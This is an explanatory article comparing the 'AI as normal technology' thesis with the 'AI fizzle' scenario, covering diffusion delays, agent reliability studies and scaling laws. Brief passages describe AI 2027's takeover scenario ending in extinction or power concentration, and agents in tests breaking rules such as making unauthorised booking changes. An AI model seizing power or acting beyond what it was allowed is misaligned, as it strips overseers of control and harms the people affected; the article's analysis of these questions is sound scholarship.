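# AI as a normal technology, and the scenario in which AI progress fizzles

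## What "normal technology" and "AI fizzle" mean

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will change society much as electricity and the internet did, deeply but over decades, with people and institutions still in control of it. The "AI fizzle" is the slightly older idea that AI's abilities will stop growing, or become too expensive to extend, leaving a useful tool that falls well short of expectations. Both are alternatives to the belief that AI will soon outgrow human control. Readers often confuse the two, but they make different claims, so evidence for one can be irrelevant to the other.

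### The essay and its three claims

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, set out the normal technology thesis in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use and that brings its full benefits only after those industries reorganise around it. The usual example is electricity, which lit streets, drove factory machines and later ran computers.

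Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. It describes present AI as a tool, which people misunderstand if they picture it as a humanlike intelligence. It predicts that transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. They present this as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and forecast only as far as a world with AI far more advanced than today's. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

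Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They want governments to favor strengthening society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, which they call resilience, over restricting the technology. If AI is normal, they think drastic restrictions would do damage, because its main harms would be familiar ones such as inequality.

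Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent. The term refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that outdid leading chemists, lawyers and generals at their own work would be a candidate, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not, because it can do nothing else.

Both sides of the debate use AI 2027 as a contrast, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research, speed up their own improvement and reach superintelligence within a few years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize its ending as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

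The AI 2027 team more or less accepts the description without the prediction. In a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two teams agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. By that they mean something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do so faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

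People still disagree about whether such systems are close. The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, all later than the scenario's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can build strong AGI at all without a long period of feedback from real-world use.

### What "normal" covers

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered readers who had taken "normal" to mean unremarkable. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word means neither mundane nor predictable. Nobody could have predicted the social effects of cars or social media from the technology alone, because those effects depended on how people used it. They expect the same of AI and cite examples from recent years. AI companions and "AI psychosis", a harm they link to chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers, while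 AI manipulation of elections, which many had thought imminent, had not materialised by the time they wrote. They concede that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, except that it would have lost the contrast with superintelligence.

A normal technology can still cause a good deal of turmoil. The journalist Derek Thompson makes this point with historical cases in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Railways, Standard Oil and AT&T brought bubbles or monopolies. The combustion engine displaced farm workers. American meatpacking and coal mining had years of serious safety problems before regulation caught up. So a crash in AI shares, a wave of layoffs or a serious accident would not by itself refute the thesis that AI is a normal technology.

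A thesis this permissive is hard to test, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly admit this when they call it a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. Its testable predictions are that AI's effects will arrive slowly and that humans will stay in control.

One reader made the opposite objection in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, arguing that the thesis allows for AI too strange to be called normal. Narayanan, the reader wrote, seems to foresee chief executives handing most of their large decisions to AI, a role that has little in common with smartphones or autocorrect. The objection to the word seems fair, but it does not affect the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not classify technologies as normal or abnormal by how impressive they are.

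### From capability to productivity

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide restates the core of the thesis, which is that a long causal chain lies between a rise in AI capability (what a system can do under test) and any effect on society. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the essay for a World Bank conference, gives an example of each link. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the product, for instance to build simple apps for themselves. The last link is adaptation, in which organisations, habits and laws change around the technology. His example is software tailored closely to each person. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that constraints outside the AI model, which they call speed limits, slow every link.

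Deployment means making a capability available to users, which a company can now do overnight. Diffusion is the spread of the technology into regular productive use, including the changes in habits, organisations and rules that this requires. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, show the gap between the two. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day, according to the guide. Use jumped only when OpenAI changed the product so that GPT-5 chose the model automatically. This example illustrates the distinction, but it covers one feature of one product and is weak evidence of how fast AI spreads in general.

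Economists look for the later stages of diffusion in figures for labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. This implied a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that an hour of work with AI is about 25% more productive. On these numbers, the rise was small mainly because people used AI for so few hours.

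Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, and it is the usual measure of technical progress. Its growth is whatever remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of extra capital and extra labour:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is capital's share of income, often about one third. Suppose a firm buys servers that raise its capital stock by 12%, keeps its staff's hours the same, and produces 6% more. Its labour productivity has risen by 6%, but the extra capital accounts for 4 points of that, so TFP has risen by only 2%. The difference matters for AI because data centres require heavy investment, which can raise output per hour even where the technology itself adds little.

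### The fizzle and the five worlds

The name "AI-Fizzle" comes from *Five Worlds of AI* (April 2023), in which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sketched five deliberately extreme futures without assigning probabilities to them. In AI-Fizzle, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. It still takes over or improves some jobs and raises productivity, but the 21st century does not become the century of AI.

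They compare an AI fizzle to nuclear power, whose seemingly limitless potential remained mostly unrealised decades later. They suggest two ways it could happen. The data and computation required might rise so steeply with performance and reliability that humans remain the better value for most jobs. Or AI might fizzle "by political fiat", as many would say nuclear power did. A political fizzle fits the term less well, because governments or voters could keep AI abilities out of use even though they existed, which is closer to blocked diffusion than to a limit on capability.

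The *AI-Fizzle* entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, defines the term more strictly, as futures in which transformative AI never arrives and AI's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution. A plateau that ended after thirty years could match Aaronson and Barak's sketch without meeting this definition.

The normal technology thesis resembles another of the five worlds, "Futurama". In that world, AI brings a revolution comparable to the scientific, industrial or information revolutions, "but 'merely' those". AI systems do many of the tasks of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, and in some domains they perform at a superhuman level. People still use them as tools, and hardly anyone treats them as sentient. Most failures come from human negligence or malice. If a system is too complex to trust, the people deploying it confine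 it to an "operating envelope" that limits the damage it could do even if it behaved like an adversary. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about safety, that people can control AI systems without first working out how to give them the right goals.

Futurama differs from the normal technology thesis in two ways. Aaronson and Barak give Futurama no timetable, whereas slowness is central to the thesis. They also stipulate that Futurama turns out well on the whole, with less poverty and wider access to healthcare and education, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not promise. The inequality Narayanan and Kapoor worry about would push the same technology towards "AI-Dystopia", in which AI extends surveillance, destroys jobs and enriches a tiny elite. Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

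In the remaining two worlds, AI improves itself until it resembles an alien civilisation. This AI is benevolent in "Singularia" and causes human extinction in "Paperclipalypse".

### Two separate questions

These scenarios differ in whether AI keeps getting more capable and whether it affects society slowly or quickly. Combining these two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Effects arrive slowly, over decades | Effects arrive fast, within years |
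|---|---|---|
| Capability keeps growing | Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation: ever more able AI, which society absorbs at the pace of earlier technologies | AI 2027: AI automates AI research, and superintelligence follows |
| Capability levels off | The fizzle in its usual form: a limited tool that industries gradually put to use | A single burst: existing systems spread through workplaces in a few years, and then the change stops |

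The fizzle is a claim about AI capability and covers the bottom row, while the normal technology thesis is about when AI's effects arrive and covers the left-hand column. Both would be true in the bottom left cell, which is probably why people confuse them.

Interest in the normal technology essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor called strange. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them. A model that broke every record would therefore be evidence against a fizzle, but not against the normal technology thesis. Stronger evidence against the thesis would be existing tools transforming most office work within two years, which could happen even if AI progress had fizzled.

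However, the two questions are not fully independent, because growth in capability could reach a point where it bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They grant in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, in a loop that could speed itself up. They do not expect the loop to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system.

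The next few years may not show which camp is right. In the joint Asterisk text, both teams expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, though the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely".

### Three meanings of "human range"

The claim that AI will stay within human range is similarly slippery. It has at least three meanings, and different evidence bears on each.

"Normal technology" may mean that AI will be no better than experts at most tasks. Narayanan argues that most tasks are not like chess, where limits of computation hold human players back. He thinks there is an intrinsic limit to how well anyone can write, and that medical research is limited by missing knowledge. He and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Direct contests between AI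 and experts would test these claims.

Exam-style benchmarks would not settle whether AI is a normal technology. In the joint text, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they deny that such scores show AI can do the corresponding job. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

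A weaker meaning is that AI may beat unaided experts at some tasks but will not beat people who use AI. This follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human ability comes from mastery of tools, including AI, and is not fixed by biology. Better AI therefore also makes the people who use it more capable. But the claim is trivial unless the person adds something, because someone who just copies the AI's answers will always match it.

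The third meaning allows for the most capable AI, which may surpass people at many tasks, with or without help, and still lack the power to act on its abilities. A system might design better drug trials than any pharmacologist but be unable to enrol a patient or spend a dollar without someone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's impact depends on power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure.

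AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team's reply, quotes this passage and argues that large differences in intelligence matter even if small ones are fuzzy. It may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about either without knowing that. This is a good argument against the suggestion that intelligence is too vague to discuss, but it does not show that a more intelligent system would gain power that people had withheld from it. Test scores are poor evidence on that question. We learn more from what people permit AI systems to do and whether the systems stay within those limits.

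## Why effects may lag decades behind capability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because a new method has to become a product, gain users and change organisations before it has much effect on output. Better AI can speed up product development but often does little to speed up adoption or organisational change. Their evidence varies in strength and comes mostly from medicine, transport and the history of electricity.

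### From a new method to a changed hospital

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes three stages, invention, innovation and diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor adapted from the classic theory of how innovations spread. They later split diffusion in two, because individuals can start using a tool long before their employers reorganise around it. Narayanan's World Bank presentation gives each of the four resulting stages its own measure and speed limits.

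| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find a method that gives AI a new capability | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the method into a product | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the product | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals start to use the product | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
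| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Economic indicators | The difficulty of changing them |

To build a tool that warns hospital staff about sepsis, for example, a runaway reaction to infection that can kill quickly, researchers first need a method that can identify, from old patient records, the people who went on to develop it. They can test the method in an afternoon on records they kept back from training. If progress stalls at this stage, it is usually because researchers lack data or ideas, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* suggests that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms.

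Next, a company has to connect the method to a hospital's live records, which are often incomplete or hours out of date, and decide how high a risk should trigger an alert. An uplift study would compare wards that receive the alerts with wards that do not. The study takes months, however good the software is, because researchers have to wait for enough patients to fall ill.

Doctors and nurses then have to learn when to trust an alert. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation give them reason to be careful. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

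Finally, the hospital has to adapt. Someone must decide who answers an alert at 3 a.m., which other duties that person drops, and who is responsible if the software misses a case. Only then would the tool be likely to have a measurable effect on death rates or costs. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) said that this stage takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

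### What happened to Epic's sepsis model

Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The model used whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics to patients they already suspect of having an infection, so this input nearly revealed the answer in old records, but on a live ward it mostly reflects what a doctor has already worked out.

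This is good evidence that a tool can score well in development and perform poorly in use. It is weaker evidence that the gap must take decades to close. A careful auditor could have found the antibiotics error, and a more capable AI might find such errors routinely. But nobody could know how many cases the tool would miss on real wards without trying it there, and better AI does less to shorten that step.

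More generally, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most software for predicting people's risks still relies on simple regression, which adds up a few factors with fixed weights. Such software rarely uses random forests, which combine many decision trees and have been available since about 2001, and it doesn't use transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that new methods are slow to enter work where mistakes hurt people and where those responsible need to see why the software gave its answer.

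Regression may also dominate because complex models predict hardly any better when a hospital or insurer has only a few dozen facts about each person. Sticking with regression would then be sensible and would not be evidence of delay. Its dominance supports the thesis only in fields where the newer methods would have done clearly better, and we cannot identify those fields from its dominance alone.

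### Self-driving cars and learning by doing

Self-driving cars are a better test, because a working system has obvious benefits and companies spent billions of dollars trying to build one. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus recalls a 2016 New York Times article that began "Autonomous cars have arrived." A few years later, Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* reported that Waymo's cars had driven over 10 million miles and still fell short, whereas most people learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Cummings (2021) noted in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* that many companies had by then walked back their claims about full self-driving. She wanted companies and regulators to agree on certification before such systems reached the public.

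Marcus blames the delay on edge cases, the unusual situations that confuse a system trained mostly on usual ones. Prospect, summarising Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, gives the same reason. Edge cases are hard to learn from because they are rare. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles, a test fleet of 100 self-driving cars, each driving 100 miles a day, will meet it about once every 100 days. A fleet of 10,000 would meet it about once a day, but no responsible company or regulator would put that many cars on the road before they could handle such situations.

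Developers need people to use a system before they can improve it, and people will not use it widely until it has improved. Narayanan calls this the adoption–innovation feedback loop. He thinks it will matter more in future because AI companies have largely exhausted what a system can learn from the internet, so AI must increasingly learn by doing. Adoption would then lag behind invention and also slow it down.

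Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the sceptics were right about the delay but would have been wrong to call it permanent. How far this lesson extends depends on how much harm mistakes do. Crashes are too dangerous a way for a car to learn, but a company can let a chatbot learn from a million badly drafted emails. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and analyse highly consequential tasks separately from the rest. For everyday office work, they need a different explanation for slow change, which they draw from the history of factories.

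### Forty years to rebuild the factory

Before electricity, one large steam engine drove a whole factory through belts and gears. In his keynote, Narayanan describes how owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left everything else in place, which brought little benefit. The gains came when they realised that electric power could go wherever they needed it, so they could lay out the building around the order of the work, as on an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers, and by his account the whole process took 40 years.

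*The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), describes how slowly electricity spread. Edison and Swan introduced the incandescent lamp in 1879, and Edison's central generating stations in New York and London followed in 1881. Yet in 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. According to Devine (1983), steam engines still provided about 80% of factories' drive capacity at the turn of the century. Electric motors' share reached 78% by 1929, 45 years after they were first used in a factory.

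Productivity lagged too. David (1989) suggested that someone in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics", adapting a joke the economist Robert Solow made about computers in 1987. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, points out that computers repeated the pattern, as the expected surge in productivity arrived only in the late 1990s.

In two well-documented cases, a general-purpose technology took decades to yield large benefits. But David himself warned against taking the parallel between dynamos and computers very literally, and the warning applies at least as much to AI. Factory owners had to wait for power stations and wiring, and many had buildings and steam engines that were too good to scrap. An office worker can use an AI tool today on a computer the employer already owns. This part of the delay should therefore be much shorter for AI,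 though the part that came from working out a better way to organise production may not be.

The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good precedent for AI, but would give equal weight to two others. The great productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. If AI follows the computer, its payoff could be brief as well as late, which the history of electrification would not suggest.

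### Why benchmarks mispredict usefulness

If most of the delay comes after invention, measures of invention should be poor guides to economic effects. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint about benchmarks, the standard tests AI companies use to compare their models. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, but people misread them as measuring progress in applications.

The best-known example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology" is the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers. The essay argues that this reveals remarkably little about whether GPT-4 could practise law, because the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the subject and too little to skills that are hard to test on a computer. The exam is a reasonable test for people because a graduate who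 knows the law that well has usually picked up other abilities too, whereas a language model can have the knowledge without those abilities.

Benchmarks can also understate how useful a model is, if a product needs only a small part of what the test covers or if a person checks the model's work. The criticism therefore makes forecasts from benchmarks less certain in both directions, and does not by itself show that AI is less useful than its scores suggest.

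A second problem is that an agent's overall success rate doesn't show whether its failures are limited to certain tasks, even if the benchmark consists entirely of realistic work. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions, succeeds 70% of the time. It might always succeed on 70% of the tasks and always fail on the others, so a company could give it the first group and have people do the rest. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case someone has to check everything. Narayanan said in his keynote that none of the agent benchmarks his team looked into distinguished between these two cases.

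### Measuring the capability-reliability gap

The capability-reliability gap is the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The colleagues included Narayanan, so proponents of the thesis were testing it themselves. They defined twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people.

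- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds after someone rewords the instructions, changes the format of the data or makes a tool fail.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as making an unauthorised change to a booking, and how much harm results.

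The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also used GPT-4o to help write five paraphrases of each instruction, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

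The score for consistent outcomes shows how the method separates reliability from accuracy. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the others has a p of 1 or 0 every time, so it scores 1. An agent with a 70% chance of success at every task would, over many attempts, score (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16. Both have an accuracy of 70%. (With only five attempts per task, chance would lift the second agent's expected score to about 0.33, so the test makes erratic agents look somewhat steadier than they are.)

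The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

Over about 24 months of releases, agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Narayanan put the reliability gain at five or ten percentage points; it was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed when they retried a task they could solve, and they tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Many still had trouble when the team merely reworded an instruction, although most handled broken tools well.

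Recent models estimated their overall chances of success more accurately than earlier ones, though on GAIA they were no better at identifying which particular answers were wrong. They also broke far fewer rules in the airline tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The headline finding is a little less favorable to AI than the details are. The average leaves out safety, which improved markedly, and includes robustness to broken tools and changed formats, where most models were already too close to the maximum to improve much. An agent also loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route, which matters to an auditor but not to most customers.

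Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1. Its score falls when it begins to succeed occasionally, then rises as it improves further. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent with 95% accuracy scores at least 0.81, however its failures are distributed. High enough accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency on this measure, although the paper describes reliability as independent of capability.

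Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of real work, that they tested only one agent design on each, and that they used an AI model to judge safety. They also corrected a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier version. The finding that reliability lagged behind accuracy is credible for these tasks, but two years of data give little basis for predicting how long the lag will last.

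How much reliability matters in practice depends on whether a person checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a good assistant but unfit to run alone. The paper suggests that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review what they produce. Narayanan said in his keynote that, for now, an agent can have two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and acting without supervision. If he is right, unreliable AI can still spread quickly among people who check its work, but it will be slow to replace them.

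### Which limits could a better AI remove?

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* states that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The argument for a long lag depends on this causal claim. It is plausible as a general statement, but "many" leaves room for a lot of exceptions, and the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor list differ a good deal in how far outside AI systems they lie.

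Reliability is mostly a property of the model and the software around it, and researchers can work on it in a laboratory as they work on accuracy. Narayanan nevertheless includes it among the barriers that he says no laboratory will solve, along with connecting AI to existing systems, giving it the tacit knowledge of professions such as medicine and law, and complying with regulation. This is perhaps because developers discover many failures only when a system is in use, as the makers of self-driving cars did. But if a model rarely failed, much of the barrier would disappear once customers were satisfied that it worked.

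More capable AI could partly reduce the delays caused by integration and tacit knowledge. A sufficiently able agent could write the code that links a sepsis model to a hospital's records. It could also learn some of what an experienced nurse knows by watching and asking questions, as a new employee does. The hospital would still have to grant it access to the records and to the nurse. Users may also need less training if products become better at working out what they want and depend less on careful instructions.

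Clinical trials are harder to speed up. They often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, Narayanan said, and no computation can make a disease run its course faster. Suppose a medicine needs two years of laboratory work and twelve years of trials. An AI that cut the laboratory work to a day would shorten the total from fourteen years to about twelve. AI could still help in another way, because many drugs fail in trials. If it picked better candidates, the same number of trials would produce more medicines, even if no single trial finished sooner.

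Organisations and laws can delay a technology's effects long after the technology is capable. The guide gives the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the disadvantages of not modernising it have become obvious. Better equipment has existed for decades, so the delay cannot be due to a lack of capability. In law and scientific research, the guide argues, competition can also cancel out the gains. If AI lets both sides of a lawsuit produce twice as many documents, each has more to read and neither is better off.

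But firms can sometimes avoid such obstacles instead of removing them. A new company that builds its work around AI from the start has no old workflow to reorganise, and it can take customers from a rival that is still planning the change. This matters more in some industries than others, because it is easy to start a software firm or marketing agency, much harder to start a hospital, and impossible to start a rival air traffic control system. The argument for decades of delay is therefore strongest in medicine, government and other heavily regulated work, and weaker for firms that face open competition and can easily correct their mistakes.

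Some external limits exist because people choose to keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, which is both a forecast and a recommendation. A rule that a doctor must approve every prescription, for example, slows AI only while legislators and hospitals keep it, and competition or cost pressure could lead them to drop it without any change in the technology.

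If the obstacles to AI's economic effects arise after a model is built, people will go on removing them even if models stop improving. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argues that much of AI's economic potential already exists and that society will realise it over a couple of decades, whatever the next model can do. On this view, most of the economic change would still be to come even if AI progress fizzled.

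### Could any evidence refute it?

The thesis that AI is a normal technology looks unfalsifiable to a critic, because it seems almost tautological and no new breakthrough should undermine it. If the thesis is compatible with slow or fast adoption and with small or large harms, then calling AI normal adds nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI affects society, not a list of effects. They think this account is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence reject it, even if it seems obvious to everyone else.

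The forecast of slow effects, at least, could be clearly disproved. If hospitals across a country handed most diagnosis to AI, and adapted their staffing and liability rules, within three years of the first system able to do it, the four stages would have taken years where Narayanan and Kapoor predicted decades. They plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which currently compares AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents have reached the capability needed for transformative effects in a given field. They write that reaching such a threshold would "much more acutely stress" their claims about barriers outside the technology. If the effects then did not follow, that would be strong evidence for their claims.

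Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss breakthroughs too sweepingly. They count unreliability among the main reasons for delay, so a breakthrough that made agents dependable enough to work unsupervised should change people's minds about the speed of adoption, even though a record score on a mathematics benchmark should not.

In his July 2026 ICML keynote, Narayanan said that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. The guide had mentioned that possibility only in a footnote ten months earlier. Narayanan made it an explicit condition in the first of the talk's three arguments, but went on to explain why he was not very worried about it.

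Including the condition is more honest, but it makes the thesis harder to test. Narayanan described the discontinuity as one that leads to future impacts looking very different from past ones. If those impacts are the only sign of a discontinuity, any failure of the thesis can count as one. He could avoid this by defining a discontinuity in advance by something other than its impacts, such as a stated level of performance at AI research without human help. If effects stayed slow after AI reached that level, the thesis would be supported, while rapid effects would show where it stopped applying. Rapid effects without such an advance would refute it.

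Even if AI changes society slowly, "normal" may be the wrong word, because a slow change can still differ in kind from anything earlier technologies brought about. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply that finds significant flaws in the essay, stresses that superintelligent AI may bring tremendous changes. Evidence about hospitals and factories helps estimate how long society will have to adapt, but is much less useful for predicting the changes themselves.

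## Why AI capability might level off

The obstacles to adoption would remain even if AI kept improving, but a fizzle would require the improvement itself to stop. Each gain might eventually require an impossible amount of computation, or developers might run short of data, chips, electricity or money. AI agents might keep making too many small errors to finish long tasks. Governments might also halt development, or investors might stop funding it. By early December 2026 none of this had produced a plateau, although some of the pressures were growing.

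### Diminishing returns to computation

Developers build a language model mainly by pretraining it, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. They score it by its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computation, or compute:

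L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in training and C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is only 0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, a fall of only 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. This factor is sensitive to the exponent. With 0.054, which Kaplan and colleagues estimated by another method, it drops to about 380,000.

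Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening at the largest scales they tested, but noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero. Later researchers usually add a floor, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026):

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α

L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, A is a constant, and α is the exponent. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), researchers who leave out L∞ can easily underestimate the exponent by a factor of more than two. If the true exponent were 0.1, halving the part of the loss above L∞ would take about 1,000 times as much compute. The million-fold figure may therefore overstate the compute needed to reduce this part of the loss, while wrongly implying that training can remove all of the loss.

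It is also unclear how much the loss has to fall before a model becomes much more useful. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to resolve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models (*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, The Vanguard USA, 2026). Its loss was only 23% lower than GPT-3.5's. With an exponent of 0.05, that reduction would take about 200 times more compute, not a million. The comparison is rough, because Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on web text and OpenAI measured it on its own code. Still, it shows why a model's ability can improve substantially even when more compute lowers its loss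 only slightly.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more careful argument for a slowdown in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). He is neutral on whether the scaling law will keep holding, but he argues that steady gains have come from exponentially growing inputs, which cannot grow forever. Developers have responded by spending compute outside pretraining, on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers, and on inference scaling, which lets it think for longer about each question. Ord's *How well does RL scale?* (2025) argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer thinking. Companies pay for that longer thinking every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for pretraining only once.

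In February 2026, Ord expected a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought scaling would become perhaps half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020. He did not rule out that new kinds of scaling might replace the old ones, as successive chip technologies did under Moore's law.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that developers also get more from the compute they have. It estimates that better algorithms are worth a threefold increase in compute each year and better hardware a further 1.4-fold increase. Together these would multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy, so the million-fold increase would take about ten years. This is a good reply if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, but researchers find better algorithms partly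 by running large experiments, so progress could slow once budgets stop growing.

Running many copies of a model at once may not help much either. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents let a company solve many problems faster but add little to its chances of solving the hardest ones. He admits there is less experimental data than he would like.

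### Data, chips, power and money

Ord expects pretraining to take a smaller share of compute as developers run out of high-quality text. Reinforcement learning needs less text, but it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. If data runs short, AI might therefore keep improving at proofs and code while its legal advice or strategic judgement stays about the same.

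Companies can make more chips and electricity, given time. A shortage of either would, by itself, slow the growth of compute only until new factories or power stations opened. Companies are also looking for ways around shortages. Amazon and Alphabet, for example, design their own processors to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips.

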